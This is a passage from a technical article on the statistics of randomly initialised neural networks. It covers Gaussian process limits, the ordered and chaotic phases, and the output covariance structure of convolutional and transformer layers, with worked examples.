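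Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks by letting the first hidden layer become infinitely wide, then the second, and so on, so that each layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs. In a real network every layer is finite, so no layer after the first hidden one receives exactly Gaussian inputs, and the small errors could in principle accumulate. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the result still holds when all the hidden layers widen together, at any rates, for Gaussian weights and any continuous activation function that grows no faster than linearly. They also point out that Cho and Saul had reached the correct recursion by a faulty argument, which fed the output of a feature map back into the same map even though the output may not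 have the right number of coordinates.

Matthews and colleagues then measured how quickly random networks approach the Gaussian process limit as they widen. They passed ten random inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks and compared the outputs with samples from the matching Gaussian process. The distance between the two shrank as the networks got wider and grew as they got deeper, so a deeper network needs more width to come equally close to its limit.

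In the infinite-width limit, the outputs for a set of inputs have covariance $K \otimes I$, as in the coin-toss network. When the last layer is linear, different output coordinates are uncorrelated at any width. In the limit they are also independent, even though they use the same hidden features.

### What the limit leaves out

The Gaussian process has a fixed kernel, so conditioning on data changes its predictions but never its measure of which inputs are similar. Training a real network can change that measure, because the hidden features change. This is Matthews and colleagues' main reservation about the limit, and they recall David MacKay's remark that Gaussian processes do not learn hidden features. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) describes one such change, in which the ReLU kernel of a network that has learned features keeps its arc-cosine form but uses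 lengths and angles measured after a matrix $\Gamma$ has stretched the input space. Input directions that are important in the training data can then count for more than others. In an expansion of the new kernel, the original kernel remains the dominant part.

Lee and colleagues found no clear advantage from learned features when they compared the Gaussian process's predictions with those of trained fully connected networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the ReLU Gaussian process reached 55.7% accuracy with 45,000 training images, and the best trained ReLU network reached 53.1%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the two were almost equal, at 98.75% and 98.64%. But the experiments tested only fully connected networks, and both CIFAR-10 scores are well below what convolutional networks reach, so the comparison is weak evidence about architectures whose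 features matter most.

Small networks can predict better or worse than the Gaussian process. Matthews and colleagues compared the Gaussian process with Bayesian neural networks that had three hidden layers of 50 neurons. Bayesian neural networks average their predictions over all weights that fit the data. The two methods agreed closely on five of six datasets. On the sixth, which concerns the water resistance of yacht hulls, the finite network predicted better.

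The limit also removes the difference between one network's kernel and the average kernel, which can be considerable when the layers are narrow.

### Order and chaos

A fixed point of the map is a similarity that a layer leaves unchanged, $C(\rho) = \rho$. The value $\rho = 1$ is always one, because identical inputs stay identical. What happens to inputs that are nearly identical depends on the slope of the map at $\rho = 1$. If the gap $1-\rho$ is small, one more layer multiplies it by approximately that slope, which Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, write as

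$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,Z)^2\right].$$

Here $Z$ is a standard normal variable, $\phi'$ is the derivative of the activation function, and $q^*$ is the variance the pre-activations settle to. For tanh, the variance often settles within four layers, while the similarity typically takes about twenty, so it is reasonable to treat the variance as fixed at $q^*$. The number $\chi_1$ is also the factor by which a layer multiplies the squared size of a small change to its input.

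When $\chi_1 < 1$, the gap shrinks at every layer and all inputs converge. Poole and colleagues call this the ordered phase. When $\chi_1 > 1$, the chaotic phase, nearly identical inputs move apart and their correlation settles at a fixed point below 1. The boundary $\chi_1 = 1$, often called the edge of chaos, is a curve in the plane of $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$. For tanh, the biases pull inputs together, while the weights combined with the curvature of the activation function push them apart. The phase depends on which effect is stronger.

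*Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) places the boundary for tanh networks at $\sigma_w \approx 1.396$ when $\sigma_b = 0.3$.

With $\sigma_w = 1$, the variance converges to $q^* \approx 0.276$, the solution of $q = \mathbb{E}[\tanh^2(\sqrt{q}\,Z)] + 0.09$. The slope at $\rho = 1$ is $\chi_1 \approx 0.70$, which is below 1, so the network is ordered. Two orthogonal inputs have a similarity of $0.09/0.276 \approx 0.33$ after one layer, due entirely to the shared biases, and their similarity continues towards 1 in later layers.

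With $\sigma_w = 2$, the variance settles at about 2.25 and the slope is about 1.33, so the network is chaotic. The biases now add only $0.09/2.25 = 0.04$ to the similarity at each layer. The similarity between orthogonal inputs rises slowly to about 0.26, and that between nearly identical inputs falls to the same value.

| Network and starting similarity | 1 layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 | Limit |
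|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no biases, from 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1 |
| tanh, $\sigma_w = 1$, from 0 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 |
| tanh, $\sigma_w = 2$, from 0 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| tanh, $\sigma_w = 2$, from 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

The tanh rows assume that both inputs already have the settled variance. With enough depth, the ordered and chaotic networks both lose the information about how similar two inputs were. The ordered network makes all inputs alike, while the chaotic network makes every pair equally unlike, even two copies of an image that differ only by slight noise.

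ReLU has no chaotic phase. Without biases, its map has slope 1 at $\rho = 1$ whatever the weight variance, because the variance only rescales the features. Setting $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ also keeps the lengths constant, and Hayou and colleagues identify this value, with $\sigma_b = 0$, as the single point that serves as the boundary for ReLU. Inputs still converge with these settings, but the gap between $\rho$ and 1 closes like $1/l^2$ instead of exponentially. For a smooth activation such as tanh at its own boundary, the gap closes more slowly, like $1/l$. This is why the tanh network with $\sigma_w = 1$ starts almost level with ReLU in the table and then keeps the inputs further apart.

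### How far signals travel

Away from the boundary, the similarity approaches its limit exponentially, and the distance from the limit shrinks by a constant factor per layer. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turn that factor into a depth,

$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\ln(\text{slope of the map at its limiting similarity})},$$

the number of layers over which the distance falls to about a third. For the two tanh networks above, $\xi$ is about 2.8 layers at $\sigma_w = 1$ and 6.7 layers at $\sigma_w = 2$. At the boundary the slope is 1 and $\xi$ is infinite.

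The same slope, $\chi_1$, also determines how gradients change as they pass backwards through the network. Under an approximation that treats the forward and backward weights as independent, each layer multiplies the average squared gradient by $\chi_1$. Over 50 layers, this multiplies it by about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ in the ordered network and about 1.6 million in the chaotic one. Schoenholz and colleagues found this exponential shrinking and growth in random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons.

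*Deep Information Propagation* argues that a network can learn only if differences between inputs survive to its last layer. The paper tests this by training tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$ and $\sigma_w^2$ between 1 and 4. Networks were trainable up to a depth of roughly $6\xi$, where $\xi$ is the depth scale over which the similarity between two inputs converges to its limit. This held regardless of the dataset, the optimiser or the training time. The paper does not explain the factor of six. If the rule also holds at $\sigma_b = 0.3$, the limit would be about 17 layers for the ordered network and about 40 for the chaotic one.

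Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, allowed a sharper test of the similarity map. Two copies of the same input receive different random zeros and become less similar, so $\rho = 1$ is no longer a fixed point and the boundary disappears. The theory therefore predicts a finite maximum depth for any amount of dropout. Dropping just 1% of the activations limited trainable networks to about 100 layers, and $\xi$ predicted the trainable region accurately. This is good evidence for the similarity map, because gradients near the old boundary keep a stable size under dropout and so can't explain why deeper networks fail to train.

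The Gaussian process shows the same pattern without any gradient training. Lee and colleagues found that its accuracy was highest along the boundary and fell off more steeply on either side as depth increased. Their explanation is that the data enter only through the difference between the kernel and its infinite-depth limit, which eventually becomes too small for the computer's number format.

All these results concern whether a network can learn at all. The networks that Schoenholz and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached 100% training accuracy but only 55% test accuracy, though they did not try to optimise test accuracy. Tamai and colleagues conclude that a deep network must be set on the boundary to generalise best, but that this is not sufficient. In practice, the initialisation does not have to be so close to the boundary, because skip connections slow the convergence of representations,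 as Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) calculate for transformers in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*.

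## Convolutional layers: channel blocks and spatial structure

Any two outputs of a fully connected layer are interchangeable, so two numbers determine its output second-moment matrix. A convolutional layer arranges its outputs in $C$ channels of $L$ positions each (for an image, the positions are pixels). It computes every position of a channel with the same small set of weights, a filter that slides across the input. The channels are still interchangeable, but the positions are not, because neighbouring positions apply the same weights to overlapping parts of the input.

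The two numbers therefore become two matrices. In their Proposition 2, Floros and colleagues prove that with i.i.d. weights and biases

$$G = I_C \otimes A + \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top \otimes B .$$

Here $I_C$ and $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ have one row and column per channel, while $A$ and $B$ have one row and column per position. If the outputs are listed channel by channel, every diagonal block of $G$ equals $A + B$ and every other block equals $B$. For a 32-by-32 colour image, $A$ and $B$ each have 1,024 rows and $G$ has 3,072.

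### The derivation

The output at position $p$ of channel $c$ is

$$z_{c,p} = \phi\Big(b_c + \sum_{j}\sum_{\beta} W_{cj,\beta}\; h_{j,\,p+\beta}\Big),$$

where $j$ runs over the input channels and $\beta$ over the offsets that the filter covers. The position $p$ appears in the features $h$ but not in the weights.

Hold $h$ fixed. The $L$ outputs of channel $c$ depend only on that channel's own filters and bias, so the lists of outputs for different channels are independent and follow the same distribution. Call its mean vector $\mu(h)$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma(h)$. From here the argument is the one for fully connected layers, with vectors in place of numbers. A block that pairs a channel with itself averages to $\Sigma(h) + \mu(h)\mu(h)^\top$, and a block that pairs two different channels averages to $\mu(h)\mu(h)^\top$. Averaging over $h$ gives

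$$A = \mathbb{E}_h[\Sigma(h)], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}_h[\mu(h)\mu(h)^\top].$$

If there is only one position, $A$ and $B$ reduce to the numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of the fully connected case. With more positions, $\Sigma(h)$ has nonzero off-diagonal entries because positions in the same channel share weights.

The argument does not depend on how the positions relate to one another. Padding, resampling or any other irregularity in the layers below can change $A$ and $B$, but cannot make the channels differ on average.

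### The spectrum

A spatial pattern $v$ with strength $u_c$ in channel $c$ gives the output vector $u \otimes v$. If all the strengths are equal, $G$ turns $v$ into $(A + C B)v$ in every channel. If they sum to zero, the $B$ terms cancel and $G$ turns $v$ into $Av$. The eigenvalues of $G$ are therefore the $L$ eigenvalues of $A$, each occurring $C-1$ times, and the $L$ eigenvalues of $A + C B$.

For a colour image, $A + 3B$ governs grey patterns, which are identical in red, green and blue, and $A$ governs patterns whose three channels sum to zero. A linear layer with zero-mean weights has $B = 0$, so each eigenvalue of $A$ occurs $C$ times. A random network that ends in such a layer therefore produces a given pattern equally strongly in every colour. For example, stripes in red alone are as strong as the same stripes in grey.

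### What the spatial block contains

For a linear layer with zero-mean weights, one more calculation gives $A$. Multiply the outputs at positions $p$ and $q$ of one channel and average over the weights. Only terms that contain the same weight twice survive, which means the same input channel and the same offset. If the filter covers $k$ positions, the layer has $N$ input channels and each weight has variance $\sigma_w^2/(kN)$, then

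$$A_{pq} = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k} \sum_\beta S_{p+\beta,\; q+\beta}.$$

Each entry $S_{pq}$ of the second-moment matrix $S$ is the average product of the features at positions $p$ and $q$ of the same input channel. The layer replaces each entry with an average over nearby entries that have the same separation $q - p$.

When $S$ depends only on the separation, this averaging changes nothing, and $A$ is a copy of $S$ apart from the two variances. This holds if the network uses circular padding, which joins the right edge of the input to the left edge, and the inputs have the same statistics everywhere, as white noise does. If $S$ varies from place to place, a single layer copies it only approximately, but each further linear layer with circular padding averages along the diagonals of the matrix again, until only the separation matters.

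White noise has $S = I$, so the formula gives a multiple of the identity (plus the bias term). A single random filter produces correlated outputs from white noise, but these correlations cancel in the average over filters. Any other spatial structure in $A$ must come from the inputs, fixed steps such as resampling, the borders or the activation function.

A matrix whose entries depend only on the wrapped separation has Fourier waves as its eigenvectors, that is, sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles across the input. If $a_d$ is the entry at separation $d$, the wave with $m$ cycles has eigenvalue $\sum_d a_d \cos(2\pi m d/L)$. Take four positions and features with autocorrelation $(1, 0.5, 0, 0.5)$, so that each position has correlation 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the position opposite:

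$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The constant pattern $(1,1,1,1)$ has eigenvalue $1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 2$. The one-cycle waves $(1,0,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$ have eigenvalue 1, and the alternating pattern $(1,-1,1,-1)$ has eigenvalue 0. Positive correlation between neighbours gives slow waves larger eigenvalues than fast ones.

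### Adding ReLU

If we apply ReLU to these outputs and use Gaussian weights, with enough input channels that the covariance hardly varies with $h$, the mean output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ at every position. Every entry of $B$ is the square of this mean, 0.159. The arc-cosine formula gives second moments of 0.5, 0.304 and 0.159 for pairs of ReLU outputs whose inputs have correlation 1, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting 0.159 from each gives the entries of $A$, which are 0.341 on the diagonal, 0.145 for neighbours and 0 for opposite positions. With three channels, the eigenvalues are as follows.

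| Spatial pattern | Linear layer (3 times each) | ReLU, channels balance out (2 times each) | ReLU, same in all channels (once each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,1,1)$ | 2 | 0.63 | 2.54 |
| $(1,0,-1,0)$ | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| $(0,1,0,-1)$ | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| $(1,-1,1,-1)$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The strong direction of the fully connected ReLU layer reappears as a uniform change across all channels and positions. With 64 channels, its eigenvalue would be about 41. The alternating pattern, which the linear layer could not produce at all, also appears weakly with ReLU.

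Depth strengthens the constant pattern further. Each ReLU layer applies the same map to the correlation between two positions as to the similarity between two inputs, so positions grow more alike from layer to layer. When a linear output layer acts directly on the four-position features, the constant pattern accounts for half of the average squared output. This share rises to 63% with one ReLU layer in between and 81% with four. *Exploring the Function Space of Deep-Learning Machines* (2017) tracks the correlation between positions through random convolutional networks and describes the "correlation inducing behavior" of ReLU. It hypothesises that filters with negatively correlated weights could counteract this effect.

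Floros and colleagues found the same ordering in a much more complicated network. They sampled random versions of a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image in several steps and then enlarges it, and computed the eigenvectors of the output second-moment matrix. The eigenvectors were wave-like, and their frequency rose as the eigenvalue fell. This trend also appeared when the probes were noisy copies of a single picture.

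### Borders

Networks usually pad the input with zeros rather than circularly, so a filter centred on an edge pixel multiplies some of its weights by zero. For a row of white noise and filters of width 3, an edge output sums two random terms instead of three, and its average square is $2/3$ of an interior output's. After a second linear layer of the same kind, on a row of four, the average squares are $5/9$ of the first layer's interior value at the edges and $8/9$ inside. $A$ is still diagonal, but its smallest entries are now at the border positions.

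Borders matter even more under the default probe in the U-Net experiments. The probe's image is all zeros, so before the first padded layer the features are the same at every position. Convolution with circular padding and resampling would both keep them the same, so the output would be flat and $A$ would have only one nonzero eigenvalue. The waves that appeared under this probe must therefore come from some part of the network that treats positions differently, and the padding is the obvious candidate.

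Floros and colleagues give another reason to suspect the padding. After training, their U-Nets modelled data concentrated near the image borders unusually well. Their experiments did not vary the padding, so its role remains a hypothesis.

### Resampling

They did test resampling, which a U-Net needs to halve and double the resolution of its features. The default implementation uses nearest-neighbour resampling, which copies or drops values without averaging them. If upsampling turns two independent values $y_0$ and $y_1$ into the row $(y_0, y_0, y_1, y_1)$, positions 0 and 1 have correlation 1 and positions 1 and 2 have correlation 0, although both pairs are neighbours. A random linear layer with filters of width 3 and circular padding changes these correlations to $1/3$ and $2/3$.

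The resulting $A$ has eigenvalues $2, 4/3, 2/3$ and $0$. In the earlier example, the two one-cycle waves had the same eigenvalue because shifting one by a single position gives the other. Here their eigenvalues are $4/3$ and $2/3$, because the copied pairs sit at fixed positions. Each further layer of this kind divides the difference by three, and $A$ approaches the matrix with autocorrelation $(1, 0.5, 0, 0.5)$. The doubling step therefore permanently favours smooth patterns, and it also favours certain locations, though this effect fades if enough convolutions follow.

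Halving can also break left-right symmetry. Nearest-neighbour halving of four positions keeps only the values at positions 0 and 2. After doubling back to four positions, a unit spike at position 0 gives $(1,1,0,0)$, while its mirror image, a spike at position 3, gives $(0,0,0,0)$. Area resampling averages each pair instead, so the two spikes give $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0.5, 0.5)$, which are mirror images.

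To look for such an effect in the real architecture, Floros and colleagues fed a centred spike into a U-Net with a symmetric initialisation scheme, so that the random filters could not cause an asymmetric response. The response was asymmetric with the default nearest-neighbour layers, but the asymmetry disappeared with area resampling. The first eigenvector of the output second-moment matrix also changed with the resampling method. These details are visible in the matrix before any training, but a description such as "convolutional networks prefer waves" would miss them.

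### Which pixels the gradient reaches

According to Theorem A.2 of Movahedi and colleagues, the input-gradient matrix, which has one row and one column per input pixel, is a multiple of the identity at every input for any ReLU network, fully connected or convolutional, without pooling or skip connections. The theorem is correct for fully connected networks, but for convolutional networks it needs an extra condition that the proof omits.

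The proof begins with one hidden layer. The gradient of the output is $\sum_i \omega_i \varphi_i$, where the sum runs over the active neurons, $\varphi_i$ is the weight vector of neuron $i$ and $\omega_i$ is its weight in the last layer. In the average outer product of the gradient with itself, the cross terms vanish because products of different $\omega_i$ average to zero. Each remaining term is proportional to the average of $\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top$, with draws in which the neuron is inactive counted as zero. Since $\varphi_i$ and $-\varphi_i$ are equally likely and exactly one of them makes the neuron active, this is half of the average over all draws, which is a multiple of the identity. Induction extends the result to deeper networks.

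The last step assumes that every neuron has a weight for every pixel. A convolutional neuron has weights only for the pixels in its window, so its average $\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top$ is a multiple of the identity on those pixels and zero elsewhere. Adding up all the windows gives a diagonal matrix whose entry for each pixel is proportional to the number of windows that contain it.

The same sign-flip argument works at every layer, so the matrix is still diagonal in a deep convolutional ReLU network that ends in a fully connected layer. Each diagonal entry counts the routes from its pixel to the last convolutional layer, with one choice of window at each step.

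The matrix is isotropic if every pixel has the same number of routes, as with circular padding and filters that move one pixel at a time. Zero padding makes the numbers unequal. Under a 3-by-3 filter, an interior pixel falls in nine windows, an edge pixel in six and a corner pixel in four. After two such layers, the corner's average squared gradient is $25/81$ of an interior pixel's, or about 31%. Without padding, a corner pixel has one route through two layers and an interior pixel has 81.

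Stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at a time, also affects the matrix. Filters of width 3 with stride 2 cover pixels alternately once and twice, so the diagonal has a fine grid pattern even with circular padding. Filters that move by their own width cover every pixel once and leave the matrix isotropic.

This is a modest correction to Theorem A.2 for most images, since a single padded layer affects only the outermost 124 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 image. Each further layer extends the weaker band inwards by one pixel.

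### Average pooling

Pooling has a far larger effect. Theorem A.3 of Movahedi and colleagues concerns a single linear filter followed by global average pooling, which averages each channel over all its positions. They describe the resulting input-gradient matrix as diagonal, with each pixel weighted by how often the filter covers it. Their formula for the diagonal is right, but the matrix also has nonzero entries off the diagonal, as a worked example in their paper shows.

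The example has three pixels and a filter with two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The filter produces $\theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$ and $\theta_1x_2 + \theta_2x_3$, and pooling averages the two. The gradient is $\tfrac12(\theta_1,\; \theta_1+\theta_2,\; \theta_2)$, so for independent zero-mean weights the matrix is proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

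The diagonal $(1, 2, 1)$ gives the number of windows that cover each pixel. The entries next to it are nonzero because the weight $\theta_1$ multiplies both pixel 1 and pixel 2, and $\theta_2$ multiplies both pixel 2 and pixel 3. The eigenvalues are 3 for $(1,2,1)$, 1 for $(-1,0,1)$ and 0 for $(1,-1,1)$. For the input $(1,-1,1)$, the two filter outputs are $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ and $\theta_2 - \theta_1$, which cancel in the pooling for any weights. A diagonal matrix with entries 1, 2 and 1 would have no zero eigenvalue.

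This linear model ignores more input directions on larger images. Its gradient is a fixed linear function of the filter's weights, so the matrix can't have more nonzero eigenvalues than the filter has weights. For a 3-by-3 filter on a 32-by-32 greyscale image, at most 9 of the 1,024 eigenvalues are nonzero. Using more filters doesn't raise this limit, since each contributes the same matrix. With circular padding, only one eigenvalue is nonzero, because the model's output is the image's mean brightness times the sum of the filter's weights.

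Adding a ReLU between the filter and the pooling removes the exact blind spots, because the image then determines which windows are active and their contributions no longer cancel perfectly. The imbalance is still large. By a rough calculation for white-noise probes and 3-by-3 filters on the same image, the eigenvalue of the brightness direction is several hundred times the average of the others.

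Movahedi and colleagues also estimated the matrix for standard architectures, using 10,000 random networks for each. For a fully connected network, it resembled the identity. For LeNet, a small convolutional network with pooling, the nonzero entries formed a band around the diagonal, as the off-diagonal terms above suggest, and the eigenvalues covered a much wider range than for the fully connected network. The experiments on classifiers test whether training can use the weak directions.

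### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs by their spread over a batch of training data, so the input-gradient matrix depends on the data as well as the architecture. Corollary A.4 of Movahedi and colleagues covers the pooled linear filter when each position is rescaled separately. The rescaling divides each window's contribution to the gradient by the standard deviation of the filter's output there, so patches that vary a lot in the training data contribute less.

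In the three-pixel example, let each filter weight be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, as in the coin-toss network, and let the pixels be uncorrelated with variances 1, 1 and 7. The filter's output has variance 2 in the first window and 8 in the second, so the first window receives twice the weight of the second. Up to scale, the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 5 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

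with eigenvalues 7, 3 and 0. The most variable pixel now has the smallest squared gradient, a quarter of pixel 1's, and the blind direction has moved from $(1,-1,1)$ to $(1,-2,4)$.

Unlike this model, batch normalisation for convolutional layers usually computes one variance per channel across all positions, so all windows in a channel receive the same factor. The factor still varies between filters, and those that respond strongly to the training data count for less, but no patch loses weight relative to another. Movahedi and colleagues found the normalised matrix hard to compute exactly and left the normalisation layers out of most of their experiments on real images.

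### The kernel of a convolutional network

The kernel recursion for fully connected networks tracks one number for each pair of inputs. A convolutional network needs one for each pair of inputs and each pair of positions. Write $K_{pq}(x,x')$ for the average product of the feature at position $p$ for input $x$ and the feature at position $q$ for input $x'$. One layer averages these entries over the filter window,

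$$K_{pq}(x,x') \;\to\; \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\sum_\beta K_{p+\beta,\;q+\beta}(x,x'),$$

and then applies the similarity map of the activation function. This array contains the spatial matrices from earlier in the section: setting $x' = x$ and averaging over the probes gives $S$.

Novak, Xiao and colleagues proved in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018) that the outputs become a Gaussian process as the numbers of channels in all hidden layers grow together. The result holds with or without pooling and for every activation function in common use. As with fully connected networks, the limiting covariance has the form $K \otimes I$, where $K$ is a kernel.

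The classifier's last layer decides which entries of the array count. One option is to flatten the features into a long list and apply a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every position. The other is global average pooling followed by a fully connected layer. The corresponding kernels are

$$K^{\text{flat}} = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{L}\sum_p K_{pp}(x,x'), \qquad K^{\text{pool}} = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{L^2}\sum_{p,q} K_{pq}(x,x').$$

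The flattened kernel compares each position of one image only with the same position of the other, while the pooled kernel compares each position of one image with every position of the other.

### Why weight sharing disappears

A locally connected network has the same windows as a convolutional network but uses separate, independent weights at each position. It therefore lacks translation equivariance, the property that shifting the input shifts the features by the same amount. Many explanations of why convolutional networks do well on images rely on this property.

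In the infinite-channel limit without pooling, the two networks have the same kernel. When $q = p$ in the window average above, every term on the right also pairs a position with itself, so the entries for different positions never influence the same-position entries. Weight sharing affects only the entries for different positions, which are zero at every hidden layer of a locally connected network because its weights at different positions are independent. A flattened readout uses only the same-position entries, so equivariance has no effect on the predictions of the Gaussian process.

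The table gives the cosine similarity that random linear networks with circular padding and no biases produce between two four-pixel images, $x = (1,0,0,0)$ and its shifted copy $x' = (0,1,0,0)$. No pixel is nonzero in both images, so all the same-position entries are zero and stay zero at every layer.

| Network | Flattened readout | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0 | 1 |
| Locally connected | 0 | 0 |

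Only the convolutional network with pooling gives the image and its shifted copy the same output. This also holds with ReLU layers, because shifting the image shifts all the features and their average doesn't depend on position. For a locally connected network, pooling gives the same kernel as a flattened readout, up to scale.

### What trained networks add

Novak and colleagues compared these models on CIFAR-10 using eight-layer ReLU networks. Fully connected models did worst, both as trained networks and as Gaussian processes. The Gaussian processes for convolutional and locally connected networks performed identically, as the theory requires, and trained locally connected networks performed about as well as these. Pooling gave the best results for both trained networks and Gaussian processes.

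Padding also affected accuracy. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, the Gaussian process for a network with zero padding outperformed the one for an unpadded network as depth increased. At 15 layers, the unpadded network's output had shrunk to a single position. In another comparison, a readout from the centre pixel alone did worse than one from all positions, and Novak and colleagues conjecture that it overfits to features in the middle of the image. The route count above is consistent with this, since without padding the central pixels have far more routes to the output than the corner pixels.

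With small learning rates, trained convolutional networks without pooling came close to the Gaussian process or fell short of it, but with ReLU and large learning rates they clearly outperformed it. Locally connected and fully connected networks showed no such advantage, so equivariance seems to help finite trained networks in a way the Gaussian process limit does not capture. Novak and colleagues leave open how much of the gain comes from finite width and how much from the training method.

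Far fewer comparisons exist for networks with pooling, because computing the kernel requires all pairs of positions, about a million numbers for each pair of CIFAR-10 images. Sampling random networks instead gives an estimate of the kernel, with variance inversely proportional to the number of networks times the number of channels. In the only exact comparison on the full dataset, the Gaussian process with pooling had a test error of 22.57%, compared with 14.85% for the best trained network with pooling.

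The disappearance of weight sharing also depends on the assumption that the weights within a filter are independent. If the weights at offsets $\beta$ and $\beta'$ have a covariance $V_{\beta\beta'}$, the window average for a single position becomes

$$\sigma_b^2 + \sum_{\beta,\beta'} V_{\beta\beta'}\, K_{p+\beta,\;p+\beta'}(x,x'),$$

which includes pairs of different positions. The same-position entries no longer form a closed system, and from the second layer on the convolutional and locally connected kernels differ even without pooling.

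*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) finds spatial correlations within the filters of every layer of a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with stronger correlations in later layers. It finds no evidence of correlations between channels. Proposition 2 requires independence only between output channels, so its block form would still hold with spatially correlated filters. The spatial block $A$ would change, because filters whose neighbouring weights tend to share a sign produce smooth patterns even from white noise.

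## Transformer layers: repeated eigenvalues and the mixing of tokens

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as word pieces or small square patches of an image, and stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Attention layers mix information across tokens. Between attention layers, MLPs (small fully connected networks) process each token separately, with the same weights for every token. In a transformer that generates images, the last layer also processes each token separately, turning its vector into the pixels of one patch.

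Because the last layer uses the same weights for every token, its outputs for different tokens are correlated, like the outputs of a convolutional filter at different positions. Floros and colleagues show in their Proposition 3 that if this layer is linear, with i.i.d. weights and biases of mean zero, the output second-moment matrix is

$$G = Q\,(A \otimes I)\,Q^\top .$$

The matrix $A$ has one row and column for each of the $T$ tokens, and $I$ has one row and column for each number that the layer produces per token. The matrix $Q$ is a fixed permutation that moves each number to its pixel. $G$ has at most $T$ distinct eigenvalues, however many pixels the image has.

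### The derivation

Let $h_t$ be the vector of token $t$ just before the last layer. The $k$-th output for this token is $z_{t,k} = w_k \cdot h_t + b_k$, where the weights $w_k$ and the bias $b_k$ are the same for all tokens. Each weight has variance $\sigma_w^2$ and each bias has variance $\sigma_b^2$.

Hold the vectors fixed and average the product of $z_{t,k}$ and $z_{s,l}$ over the last layer's weights. If $k \neq l$, the two numbers use different weights and biases, so the average is zero. If $k = l$, it is $\sigma_w^2\, h_t \cdot h_s + \sigma_b^2$, which is the same for every $k$. Averaging over the rest of the network and the probes gives

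$$A_{ts} = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[h_t \cdot h_s] + \sigma_b^2 .$$

The calculation is the same as for a linear convolutional layer, with tokens in place of positions and the numbers within a token in place of channels. If the layer had an activation function or weights with a nonzero mean, the formula would gain a term $B \otimes \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, as it does for convolutions, and $G$ could have up to $2T$ distinct eigenvalues. The rearrangement $Q$ changes which pixel an entry belongs to but not the eigenvalues.

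### Counting the eigenvalues

Each eigenvalue of $A$ appears in $G$ once for every number in a patch. A grey image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 outputs, and the patch size determines how many patches they form.

| Patch size | Tokens | Pixels per token | Most distinct eigenvalues | Each occurs at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 256 | 1 | 256 | once |
| 2 × 2 | 64 | 4 | 64 | 4 times |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 times |
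| 8 × 8 | 4 | 64 | 4 | 64 times |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 256 | 1 | 256 times |

With a single patch, the transformer's last layer is an ordinary linear layer and the matrix is isotropic.

A row of four pixels with patches of two shows what the repeats mean. Suppose that

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A \otimes I = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

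The constant pattern $(1,1,1,1)$ and the alternating pattern $(1,-1,1,-1)$ both have eigenvalue 3, while $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,-1,1)$ have eigenvalue 1. A random transformer with this $A$ therefore produces the finest possible stripes as strongly as uniform brightness. In the four-pixel convolutional example, by contrast, the constant pattern had eigenvalue 2 and the alternating pattern had eigenvalue 0. The strength of a pattern in a transformer depends on how it changes from patch to patch, not on what it looks like inside a patch.

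Floros and colleagues tested this on the diffusion transformer (DiT), with eight layers and greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. They found many repeated eigenvalues, and more with 4 by 4 patches than with 2 by 2. They did not find the wave-like eigenvectors of the convolutional U-Net. The repeats may be part of the reason, because any mixture of eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue is also an eigenvector, and the software returns an arbitrary set of them.

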